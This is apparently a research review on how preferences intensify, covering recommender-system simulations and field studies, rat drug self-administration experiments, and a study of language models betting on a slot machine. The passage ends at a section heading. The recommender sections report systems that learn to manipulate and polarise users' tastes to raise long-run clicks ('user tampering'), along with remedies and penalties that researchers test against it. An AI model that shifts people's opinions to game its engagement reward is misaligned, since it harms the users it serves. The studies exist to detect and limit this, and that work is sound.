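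Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Typically, a single type of user made up almost the whole audience after a few hundred steps. Better predictions do not fully explain the extra shift, because among equally accurate recommenders, those with population-based training caused more shift once accuracy passed 60%, though less below that.

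As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices accuracy now to make its environment easier, the next learner placed there gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to favour the first learner. Swapping brought behaviour in both simple tests close to normal, although small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the outer loop acted at every step. It did not work well in the news feed. Swapping removes the advantage a learner gains by changing its own audience, but it does not stop recommendations from changing people.

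The outer loop selected for consequences that ordinary training had ignored, so the learner behaved differently even though it was scored the same way and had the same options.

### A recommender that polarises users

Reinforcement learning makes the incentive easier to find, because it credits a system for later clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses the term "user tampering" for cases where a system manipulates people's opinions or tastes to earn more clicks in the long run.

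This differs from tampering with a reward signal because the system changes the person whose clicks it counts, while the click counter remains accurate. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for reward tampering therefore fail here. One remedy that might still work is to judge recommendations by a fixed model of the user's tastes, much as an agent can judge plans by its current reward function. But if the user becomes interested in politics for their own reasons, a system with an outdated model will keep hiding political content from them.

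Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a Q-learning system would discover user tampering. The system recommended 30 articles to each simulated user, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 for each click. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. Showing left-wing or right-wing users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, and stress that their model of it is highly simplified.

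With left-wing users, the system spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, when these users had become more left-wing, it recommended left-wing articles. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. It recommended centrist articles to centrists, whose tastes it could not usefully shift. It used the same strategy on polarisable users who had not appeared in training.

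Tampering could increase the total number of clicks. The strongly left-wing user would click on about 12 articles if shown only left-wing ones. If eight right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the 75% limit, the system would get 0.8 clicks from those and 16.5 from the remaining 22, for a total of 17.3. The actual gain was much smaller. A simple rule that recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. It also polarised users slightly by accident, since some of its random choices came from the opposing side. Even so, repeated training runs kept producing the tampering strategy.

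A click was worth 1 throughout, so the system gave up early clicks to get more later. Only the simulated users' preferences intensified, because the programmers had written that into the rules.

### Estimating and penalising shifts in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to predict how a new recommender would change people's tastes before a company releases it:

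1. They collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what people chose.
2. They train a network to infer each person's tastes from that history, assuming a known rule for how tastes lead to choices.
3. They simulate the new recommender one step at a time, using the network to predict both the person's choices and the resulting change in tastes.
4. They compare the predicted tastes with "safe" ones, and penalise the recommender for choosing items that would appeal much less to a person with safe tastes.

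No one knows how tastes should change, so the researchers use two rough standards. One is the person's original tastes. The other is the tastes the person would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which the researchers treat as an approximation of natural change.

They tested the method on simulated users over 10-step sessions. The table gives users' total engagement with the chosen items according to their actual tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have had with random recommendations.

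| Recommender | Actual tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but did so by recommending items that users would originally have found slightly unappealing. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might find hard to accept.

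Those recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to train on a learned model of its users instead, and when Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised system this way, the results were nearly as good. Estimates from the learned model overstated how well the unpenalised long-term system performed, but still placed it below the penalised one. The researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real people's tastes probably change in more complicated ways.

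### What YouTube's recommendations do

Researchers can run a counterpart to these simulations on a real platform by testing whether recommendations lead people to content they would not have chosen anyway. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts that began with identical histories. The researchers selected 125 histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing a research company had recorded in 2021 and 2022. Most of the 125 came from people who watched a lot of far-right videos.

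For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. It did not noticeably grow or shrink as the bots watched more videos.

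In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching the videos a moderate user had watched. Far-right videos almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 moderate ones, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos before switching. The homepage adjusted more slowly, particularly after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. YouTube's estimate of a person's tastes therefore weakened once the behaviour it was based on stopped, at least in the sidebar.

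Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch. Because the bots have no tastes that could change, they can isolate the recommender's part in the feedback loop. But the people whose viewing histories were used had already been using YouTube, so what the researchers count as their own preference includes any effect of earlier recommendations. The findings also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce the spread of borderline content. In addition, the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

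People who watched several far-right videos in quick succession later watched more partisan content than bots that followed recommendations from the same point. The recommender did not cause that difference, so the people's interest had probably grown. The burst of viewing may have caused that growth or been an early sign of it.

### Changing what people see

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with a total of 8,883 people, on whether recommendations change people's opinions. The researchers built a video site that resembled YouTube, with videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

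In three of the experiments, people answered a survey about their opinions, then returned a week later to watch up to five videos and answer a second survey. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, while for others the four were evenly split. People watched for 23 minutes on average, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab.

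The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the "rabbit hole" theory by assigning people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and again found little effect. The choice of opening video did affect moderates, so the videos could influence some people. Liu and colleagues caution that their experiments cannot rule out effects that take longer to build up or occur only in a small, susceptible group.

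*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) cites 2023 trials on large platforms in which altering people's feeds had limited effects on their attitudes. Liu and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but did not detectably change their views.

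A later experiment on X during the 2024 US election had a measurable effect by targeting hostility between political opponents. An expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain suggested that this helps explain the mixed results of earlier trials, which mostly adjusted the ideological balance of what people saw. The expert also warned against generalising from a short study of people whose feeds were full of politics at a heated time.

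Kalimeris and colleagues ran a three-week trial on Facebook that concerned tastes more than opinions. They identified people whose feeds over a week had averaged more than a quarter videos with borderline nudity. For about 37,000 of them, Facebook cut the ranking score of such videos by 90%, while a similar number kept their usual feed. The first group saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. If the feed had made people crave these videos, showing them fewer should probably have made them less engaged. The result fits better with the explanation that the system had overestimated their interest, as the news app did when only the app learned. However, the trial did not measure tastes directly, and people may comment less on videos they would rather not admit to watching.

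### Why simulations and field studies disagree

In simulations, users' tastes tend to become more extreme or shift to suit the recommender. In the experiments on people, recommendations change what participants watch far more than what they think.

Much of this disagreement comes from assumptions about whether recommendations change people. Jiang, Krueger, Kasirzadeh and their colleagues all programmed their simulated users to change in response to recommendations, then studied how a system would behave. Their results show what can happen if real people change in the same way. The experiments with real people tested this assumption and found that any effect was too small to detect over a short period.

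The two kinds of study also measure different things. In the simulations, a user's preference is a tendency to click, while the studies of real people survey their opinions. A person can click on more videos about gun control without changing their mind about it, and an opinion survey would not detect a growing interest in political videos.

The effect also takes time to build. In the news app example, the reader's chance of clicking on politics rises by only half a percentage point after the first day, but by 15 points after ten days when both the app and the reader change. An experiment that asked 4,500 people in each of two groups one yes-or-no question could not detect a half-point shift, because the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 1 point. Asking several questions would help, but a single session is still a poor test for an effect that compounds.

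However, if such growth were common, it should show up in long-term records. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that followed people's viewing over many months and found that, on average, their consumption of radical videos did not rise. This is good evidence against steady growth in most people, though an average could hide a small group whose interest keeps growing.

Real recommenders may also be less manipulative than the simulated ones. Companies adjust their systems in response to criticism, as YouTube did in 2019, and a system trained to predict the next click may never discover the long-term strategies that Kasirzadeh and Evans found. Most field studies also remove the feedback loop that drives the simulations, because they replay old histories or fix the recommendations in advance. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization* keeps the loop, combining a model with experiments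 on hundreds of people whose behaviour changed the rankings. It concludes that rewarding engagement and personalising the rankings both amplify extremism and polarisation. Recommendations that respond to users may therefore have effects that fixed ones don't, although these experiments were much smaller than those of Liu and colleagues.

### Choosing, habit and self-imposed limits

Choosing something can change how much a person likes it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people who chose between two options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens most often when people start with weak or uncertain preferences, which suggests that control over a feed is more likely to create new tastes than to strengthen firm ones.

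Some apparent changes in preference may reflect preferences people already had. If a person rates two songs equally and then picks one, they may have liked it slightly more from the start, and a second rating will tend to reflect that. Comparing their ratings with those of a yoked partner, for whom a computer picked the same song, would show how much the act of choosing contributes.

Evidence on screen time comes closer to measuring how strongly people want what their feeds offer. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave people a way to limit their future phone use. People used it, and their screen time fell. They gave up some control over their inputs in advance, which suggests they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to. Hours of use are therefore a poor guide to how much people value a feed when they reflect on it.

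In the same experiment, researchers paid some people to use social media less for a while, and they continued to use it less after the payments ended. If a period of lower use weakens later demand, then ordinary use probably strengthens it. The result is some of the best evidence that people's desire to use a feed can grow. But the payments changed how much people used social media without changing who chose what they saw, so the growth may come from exposure alone.

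## Self-administered drugs: control, access and escalation

Experimenters who give drugs to rats can vary choice and exposure separately, because they decide which animals get a lever and how much of the drug each animal receives. They can also measure how hard an animal will work for a dose. These experiments include some of the clearest cases of a preference growing stronger. In most of these cases, though, the preference grew after a change in the amount or timing of exposure, and the groups being compared had the same control over the drug.

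### Electrodes in the brain

The first striking experiments used electrical brain stimulation rather than a drug. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) described rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each rat had three hours in which pressing the lever delivered a brief pulse of current and 30 minutes in which pressing had no effect. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed regularly for long periods when the current was on.

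Before any rat had a lever to stimulate itself, one had learned to prefer the place where it received electrical stimulation. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999) recounts that Olds controlled the current with a hand-held button, giving the rat short bursts as it wandered around an open space. The rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often later rats pressed a pedal that could send current to their brains. With the current off, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, mostly by accident, and then five times an hour or less. With the current on, it pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. Rats reached 7,000 presses an hour when the current went to the most effective part of the brain.

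Olds also measured how much shock the rats would tolerate for brain stimulation. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at another. The shock increased until the rat refused to cross. Some well-fed rats tolerated at least twice as much shock for brain stimulation as rats that had gone 24 hours without food tolerated for a meal.

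This preference was extreme, but it did not keep growing. One rat pressed about 5,000 times an hour on each of 15 days, which may have been close to the fastest it could go. Another, with its electrode in a different place, pressed about 750 times an hour over the same number of days and did not speed up, though it had plenty of room to do so.

When Olds made rats run through a maze to reach the pedal, their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 on the next three. Rats running for food improved at least as quickly, so it is more likely that both groups were learning the route than that desire for the pedal was growing.

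Longer access did not reliably increase pressing either. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session and only 1,000 times in a whole day when it had constant access.

### The progressive-ratio test

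Olds's grid measured how much pain an animal would accept to get stimulation. Drug researchers usually measure how many times an animal will press a lever, using a progressive-ratio test in which each dose requires more presses than the last. In *Dissociation Between Incubation of Cocaine Craving and Anxiety-Related Behaviors*, Nicolas, Russell and colleagues (2022) required 2 presses for the first dose of cocaine, then 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 20, 25, 32, 40, 50, 62, 77, 95 and so on. The test ended when a rat had gone 30 minutes without earning a dose. The last requirement the rat completed is its breaking point.

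Because the number of presses required for each dose rises so steeply, a small difference in doses can represent a large difference in work. A rat with a breaking point of 50 earns 11 doses for 215 presses in total, while a rat with a breaking point of 95 earns only three more doses but makes 449 presses.

The breaking point roughly measures how much effort a rat will make for the drug, but it is imperfect. Cocaine is a stimulant, so doses earned early in the test may make the rat more active later. A rat may also press for longer because it has lost interest in everything else.

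In *Intranasal cocaine self-administration in male mice*, mice kept responding at high rates as the number of presses required for a dose rose from 1 to 20 over several sessions. Mice that received salt water instead barely pressed, so simple restlessness doesn't explain why animals work for cocaine in the first place.

### The same dose without control

If control itself strengthens a preference for a drug, an animal that gives itself the drug should differ from a yoked partner that passively receives the same doses. Most experiments that make this comparison have looked for the difference in the brain.

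*Withdrawal from Cocaine Self-administration and Yoked Cocaine Delivery* reports an experiment with 8–10 rats per group and 16 daily two-hour sessions. The researchers then measured receptors for glutamate, a chemical that excites brain cells. In the dorsal striatum, a region involved in habits, both cocaine groups had more of one type of receptor than rats given salt water. In the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, a component of another receptor increased only in the rats that had pressed for their cocaine.

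The passive rats pressed the two levers in their cage about equally, but neither lever had ever given them cocaine, so their pressing is little evidence of how much they wanted it.

More differences appeared after 10 days of extinction training, in which pressing the lever no longer delivered cocaine. The rats that had controlled their doses had 45% more of the first type of receptor in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward, and 47% less in the dorsal striatum. Their passive partners showed neither change. But only the active rats had to unlearn pressing the lever for cocaine, so the training may have caused these differences.

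Smaga, Wydra and colleagues (2021), in *The NMDA Receptor Subunit (GluN1 and GluN2A) Modulation*, give some support to that explanation. They used the same yoked design, with 7 or 8 rats per group, and then kept the animals off cocaine for 10 days under one of four conditions: living with other rats and toys, living alone, returning daily to the test chamber with its levers removed, or extinction training. One receptor component increased at the synapses of two brain regions, but only in rats that had both controlled their own cocaine intake and gone through extinction training.

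In *cAMP-mediated upregulation of HCN channels in VTA dopamine neurons promotes cocaine reinforcement*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that cocaine changed rats' dopamine cells whether or not the rats controlled when they received it. Some rats pressed for cocaine in three-hour sessions over 10 days, while others passively received cocaine or salt water at the times recorded from the first group. Both cocaine groups developed a stronger current through channels that help regulate how dopamine cells fire. When Mu and colleagues blocked these channels in rats trained to take cocaine, the rats worked less for it on a progressive-ratio test.

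A change that seems to support working for cocaine can therefore develop in an animal that has never controlled its supply. Mu and colleagues did not test whether the passive rats would work harder for cocaine than rats new to the drug.

Some apparent effects of control come from prediction instead. Wise and colleagues describe a burst of glutamate near the dopamine cells when an experienced rat receives cocaine. Rats show this burst if they earned their earlier doses or if an experimenter gave them injections on a regular routine. Rats whose earlier doses were unpredictable, because a yoked partner controlled the timing, do not show it when another dose arrives without warning.

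Prediction may also help explain why passive delivery can be more dangerous. In a 1995 experiment, one of three littermates pressed for cocaine. Whenever it received a dose, one of the others received the same dose and the third received salt water. When sessions lasted until the first rat had taken 80 doses, significantly more rats died among those given cocaine passively than among those that pressed for it. Fewer rats died in six-hour sessions, in which they took an average of 47 doses instead of 70.

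This suggests that control can protect an animal from a drug's effects, perhaps because the animal can prepare for each dose or delay the next one. It doesn't show that control makes the drug more attractive. Yoked comparisons at high doses also have a problem, since the passive rats most sensitive to cocaine may not survive to the final test.

### Passive exposure and later demand

Alcohol studies provide more direct evidence that a preference can grow without control. Koob (2013), in *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*, reviews experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for alcohol and were then forced to breathe alcohol vapour in repeated cycles. Afterwards the rats drank much more, both during acute withdrawal and two weeks after it ended. They also had higher breaking points for alcohol than non-dependent rats.

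The vapour made the rats willing to give up more for the same drink, which fits the definition of intensification. They had control when they learned the preference and when researchers tested it, but not during the exposure that strengthened it.

Hospitals provide a rough comparison in people. After surgery, some patients press a button to get small doses of an opioid from a pump that limits how often they can have one. Others receive the drug from staff. A 2015 Cochrane review by McNicol, Ferguson and Hudcova pooled 49 trials comparing the two methods. Patients with a button used about 7 milligrams more morphine, or its equivalent, in the first 24 hours. They also rated their pain about 9 points lower on a 100-point scale.

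Having control led patients to use more opioids than the other group, but there is little reason to think that it made them like opioids more. Staff may have left some pain untreated, and a patient with a button doesn't have to wait for a nurse. Patients also gave up nothing for an extra dose except the effort of pressing the button.

### One hour or six

Before 1998, experimenters usually let rats take cocaine for three hours a day or less, because this kept their intake about the same from day to day. Stable intake made it easy to study the drug's immediate effects but not the rising use typical of addiction. In 1998, Serge Ahmed and George Koob studied this rise by comparing 12 rats that had access for one hour a day with 12 that had access for six.

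Intake stayed steady in the rats with one hour of access. The rats with six hours were taking significantly more by the fifth session than in the first, and their intake continued to rise over 22 sessions.

The first hour of each session is a fairer comparison than the daily total because both groups had equal access to the drug during that hour. According to Oxford University Press's *Animal Models of Compulsive Cocaine Use*, the long-access rats, whose sessions lasted six hours, came to take more in the first hour as well. When experimenters later tested several doses, the long-access rats took almost twice as much cocaine as the short-access rats at every dose.

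When experimenters cut long-access rats back to one hour a day, their intake fell very slowly and was still elevated two months later. Both groups had known the lever well for weeks, so learning where to find cocaine can't explain the long-access rats' higher intake.

Rats with a history of long access also have higher breaking points for heroin and methamphetamine, as well as cocaine. Koob reports that they run faster towards the drug and keep responding for it despite punishment. Their preference has intensified, as measured by persistence and exchange rate.

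But control doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because both controlled every dose they took. The six-hour rats had control for longer and also received much more cocaine. Only a yoked comparison could show how much choosing contributed.

Access alone doesn't guarantee escalation either. Burgeno, Farero and colleagues (2023), in *Cocaine Seeking And Taking Are Oppositely Regulated By Dopamine*, gave 66 rats six hours of cocaine access a day and tracked how much each took in the first hour. Intake rose steadily in 27 rats (41%) and stayed stable in the other 39. A group's average intake can therefore rise even when most of its animals don't escalate.

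Koob describes rats that could take nicotine in 21-hour sessions. They increased their intake if they had breaks of 24 or 48 hours between sessions, but not if they had a session every day. Rats with 48-hour breaks also worked harder for nicotine than those with daily access.

### Less cocaine, more work

Breaks in access may make an animal want a drug more, even if it takes less of it. Nicolas and colleagues tested this with 18 rats over 14 days. Eleven could take cocaine at any time during a six-hour session. The other seven could take it for five minutes in every half-hour, or one hour in total.

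The rats with intermittent access took less cocaine overall, but took it faster while it was available. One day and 21 days after the rats' last session, researchers let them press the lever with the usual light and tone but no cocaine. The intermittent group pressed more on both days. On day 22, researchers made cocaine available again on a progressive-ratio schedule, and the intermittent group earned more doses.

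The groups were small, with only six intermittent rats in the last test, and they were not tested this way before their access diverged. Still, the result is hard to explain by total exposure, because the group that took more of the drug was less strongly motivated.

Both groups also pressed more after 21 days without cocaine than after one day, an effect researchers call "incubation of craving". The rats had no control over the cocaine supply during this period, so drug-seeking can increase without continued use or continued control.

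The main comparisons separate control, quantity and willingness to work:

| Comparison | Difference in control | Drug received | Willingness to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours of cocaine a day against one | Longer, but both groups chose every dose | More | Higher |
| Intermittent cocaine against continuous | Shorter, but both groups chose every dose | Less | Higher |
| Alcohol vapour against none | None during the added exposure | More | Higher |
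| Active cocaine rats against yoked partners | Only the active rats chose | Same | Not compared in the studies above |

The last row is the one that would isolate control, and it is the one without a result.

### A rival reward

All of these rats had little else to do in the test chamber. In 2007, Lenoir, Ahmed and colleagues gave rats a choice between a dose of cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. About 94% preferred the saccharin. Most still preferred it when the cocaine dose was larger, and even after long access had made them escalate their cocaine intake.

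Social contact can be just as effective. Venniro and colleagues found in 2018 that rats that had learned to press a lever for methamphetamine or heroin overwhelmingly chose time with another rat over the drug.

These results complicate the evidence from breaking points. A rat can work much harder for cocaine than it used to and still prefer an alternative, such as a sweet drink, that it values even more. A high breaking point shows how hard the rat will work for cocaine when no other reward is available, so we can't infer from it how much the rat values cocaine relative to other rewards.

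An alternative reward may reduce drug-seeking only if it is available when the animal chooses. In *Exposure to sucrose during periods of withdrawal does not reduce cocaine-seeking behavior*, rats took cocaine for six hours a day over 10 sessions. Giving them sugar during withdrawal did not reduce their later attempts to get cocaine.

### A falling baseline

In Koob's explanation of escalation, a drug produces a good state, and the brain counteracts it with a process that starts slowly, lingers after the dose wears off and grows with repeated use. If the animal takes more before this process has faded, it starts from a worse state than it did the last time. Over time the brain's reward system becomes less responsive and its stress systems more active, so the animal increasingly takes the drug for relief.

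To see how this can raise intake, suppose a rat takes cocaine until it reaches 10 units above its original baseline, and each dose adds 5 units. It needs two doses at first, three if its baseline falls by 5 units, and four if it falls by 10. Intake has then doubled, although the rat is aiming for the same state and each dose has the same effect.

The main evidence comes from the technique Olds developed, in which researchers implant an electrode and find the weakest current that a rat will work for. A higher threshold suggests a less responsive reward system. In rats with six hours of access to cocaine a day, the threshold rose from session to session and did not return to normal between sessions, while in rats with one hour a day it stayed level.

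The thresholds began to rise before intake did, and the two were highly correlated. Koob's theory predicts this order, since the baseline should fall before intake rises to compensate. Thresholds also rose as intake of heroin, methamphetamine and nicotine escalated.

Experiments that interfere with the stress systems provide stronger evidence of cause. A drug that blocks a receptor for corticotropin-releasing factor, a chemical the brain releases under stress, reduced alcohol intake in dependent rats in withdrawal but not in nondependent rats. Blocking the same receptor also prevented the rise in nicotine intake after a period of abstinence.

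The theory fits the rats that had intermittent access less well. Nicolas and colleagues measured anxiety by timing how long rats took to eat a familiar treat in an unfamiliar, brightly lit cage. Neither cocaine group differed from rats given salt water, and a rat's anxiety did not predict how much its cocaine-seeking had grown. They concluded that anxiety probably doesn't drive the growth in craving during abstinence. They called this conclusion tentative because they relied on one measure and tested only males. They discarded a second test because foot shocks, which should make rats anxious, appeared to make them calmer.

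Koob's definition of a negative state includes a loss of interest in ordinary rewards as well as anxiety, and that loss could separately raise a breaking point.

### Wanting without liking

Robinson and Berridge's theory, in which "wanting" a drug can grow without any more "liking", relies on a growing response to the drug instead of a falling baseline. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) attribute this growth to repeated intermittent use, which sensitises the brain's dopamine systems in vulnerable individuals. These systems then respond more strongly to the drug and to the cues associated with it, and the cues can trigger wanting.

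Both theories can predict the same rise in intake. In Koob's, the animal needs more of the drug to offset a worsening state. In Robinson and Berridge's, cues motivate it more strongly to seek the drug, even long after withdrawal has ended. The effects of intermittent access and the growth of craving during abstinence fit Robinson and Berridge's theory well, since in both cases the animal pursues the drug more after using less of it or none.

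Burgeno and colleagues found evidence for part of each account in the same animals. They paired every dose with a light and a tone, and measured the dopamine this cue released. They did this both when the rat had just earned the cue by poking its nose into a port and when the researchers presented it unexpectedly, with the ports closed.

In the rats that escalated their drug intake, the dopamine response to an unexpected cue grew over the weeks, and the rats approached the cue more. Their dopamine response to a cue they had earned shrank. Neither dopamine response changed much in the rats whose intake was stable.

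To test whether dopamine caused the behaviour, the researchers made dopamine cells respond to light and stimulated them through optical fibres. Extra dopamine during an unexpected cue made rats approach the cue more, but when it followed an earned cue, rats with escalating intake took less cocaine.

A cue the rat has earned signals that a dose is coming and it can stop trying, while an unexpected cue signals that cocaine may be available. The rat takes more cocaine if the first signal weakens and seeks more if the second strengthens. Burgeno and colleagues conclude that no single current theory explains both effects. They also could not tell whether dopamine made the cue more attractive or just kept the rat from forgetting what it meant.

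The source of a cue therefore matters, but this doesn't show that control causes escalation. All of the rats controlled their cocaine, and most of those with long access did not escalate.

Koob's more basic objection to Robinson and Berridge, in *The dark side of emotion* (2015), is that researchers have produced little independent evidence to separate "wanting" from "liking". In the 2013 review, he adds that sensitisation of movement, in which the same dose makes a rat increasingly active, occurs independently of escalating intake. That counts against using one as a sign of the other, but it doesn't rule out a growing response to cues.

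### Does sensitisation apply to opioids?

Most of the original evidence for sensitisation came from stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine. Critics argue that dopamine matters much less for opioids, citing two brain-scan studies in which heroin or a similar drug did not measurably increase dopamine in people dependent on opioids.

Robinson and Berridge reply that the people in those studies had used heroin for about a decade, were taking methadone, and were scanned only 24 hours after their last dose. In animals, tolerance and withdrawal often hide sensitisation soon after drug use stops, and it may take days or weeks to appear.

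Two other studies did find that opioids released dopamine. In one, morphine changed the scan signal by 8–9%. The method is insensitive, and earlier work suggests that a 10% change can require a fivefold increase in dopamine.

That counters the claim that opioids leave dopamine unaffected, but it's weaker evidence for sensitisation, which means that the response grows with repeated use. The people in the two positive studies were not dependent on opioids, and a single scan of someone who isn't dependent can't show such growth.

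Robinson and Berridge also point to many studies in which pictures or other reminders of opioids produced craving in users and activated brain regions involved in reward. In one, changes in craving correlated with activity in several of these regions. These findings fit the theory, but they mostly show that cues affect people who already use opioids, not that the effect has increased. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the theory applies to opioid addiction, but it is not meant to explain all drug use, since many people take opioids to relieve withdrawal or distress and never develop lasting, compulsive wanting.

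### Bodily adaptation and learning

Learning alone can turn a light, a tone or a lever into something an animal pursues. It can also lead an animal to seek a drug again after it has stopped. Wise and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for cocaine, then replaced the cocaine with salt water for three weeks, until pressing fell from about 60 times an hour to 5. When they then injected the rats with a form of cocaine that affects the body but can't enter the brain, the rats began to press again, though less than after ordinary cocaine.

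The injection had no direct effect on the brain's reward system, so the rats must have been responding to a learned association between cocaine's first bodily sensations and what followed. They needed real cocaine to form that association, but not to act on it.

The baseline falls only if the body adapts to the drug. Without raised thresholds, withdrawal and overactive stress systems, a larger dose has nothing to relieve. The rats that breathed alcohol vapour show that this adaptation can raise intake considerably without any new learning about the lever.

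In sensitisation, repeated exposure changes how strongly the dopamine system responds, while learned cues determine when it responds. Craving grows during abstinence in a similar way, because the animal reacts more strongly to the lever and its cues even though their meaning has not changed.

Olds's experiments with rats leave open whether a strong preference can escalate without a drug. Most of the rats had only an hour of access a day, which doesn't usually cause escalation with cocaine either. Rates stayed steady or fell in the tests that lasted a day or two, but those tests were too short to rule out a slower change.

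A language model has no withdrawal to relieve and no dopamine system to sensitise, so neither can explain any escalation in its bets in a gambling game.

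## Language models that choose their own stakes

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six language models play a slot machine. The models went bankrupt far more often when they could choose how much to bet. They gained this control only after training had ended, and their weights stayed fixed during play.

### The slot machine

Each game started with $100. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so every dollar bet returned 90 cents on average. After each round, the model received its balance and recent results, then chose whether to bet again or stop. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet any amount from $5 to $100.

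The researchers also varied the prompt by adding every combination of five optional lines to a short description of the game. The lines told the model to set its own target, told it to maximise its reward, hinted at hidden patterns, stated the payout, and stated the chance of winning. This made 32 prompts, and each model played 50 games with each prompt under each betting rule.

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets | Average total bet with $10 bets | Average total bet with chosen bets |
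|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $18 | $128 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $26 | $82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $58 | $177 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $51 | $483 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $90 | $570 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | $38 | $182 |

Bet size alone explains part of this gap. A model that bets $10 at a time needs at least ten losing rounds to lose $100, and none of the six models averaged more than about nine rounds with fixed bets. A model that chooses its stake can lose everything in one round. Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt on a large first bet in 320 of its 769 bankrupt games. Those games can't involve escalation or an attempt to win back losses, because there were no earlier rounds.

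Most of the models lost roughly 10 cents per dollar bet under both rules, as expected from the odds. They lost more money when they chose their stakes mainly because they bet more in total.

### Equal limits on the stake

To make the comparison fairer, Lee and colleagues set the same maximum bet for both groups of games. In one group the model had to bet the maximum every time, and in the other it could bet any amount up to the maximum. Three commercial models played with all five lines added to the prompt. Bankruptcy was still more common when the models chose their stakes, by 7.3 percentage points at a $10 maximum, 37.3 at $30, 22.0 at $50 and 45.3 at $70.

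Control over the stake made a consistent difference only when the prompt contained a lot of encouragement or information about gambling. With none of the five lines added to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt at any of the four maximums, whether or not they chose their stakes. Gemini went bankrupt more often with chosen stakes at two of the maximums and less often at the other two.

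With the same $70 maximum, GPT-4o-mini also played differently when it could choose a smaller stake. When every bet had to be $70, it bet in only 36% of games and always stopped after its first loss. When it could bet less, it bet in every game and always continued after its first loss.

At the $70 maximum, Gemini bet in every game under both rules, which makes its results easier to interpret. With the set stake, it bet an average of $64.50 per round for 2.9 rounds and went bankrupt in 20% of games. With chosen stakes, it bet less per round, $47.90, but played for 5.9 rounds and went bankrupt in 62% of games.

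The longer games put more money at risk, so the researchers also compared games by the total amount bet. By the time Gemini had bet $200, it had gone bankrupt in 18% of games with the set stake and 34% with chosen stakes, a smaller gap than before this adjustment. However, Gemini stopped after its first loss in 43% of the set-stake games where it lost a bet, so many of those games ended before reaching the same total.

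### Betting again after a loss

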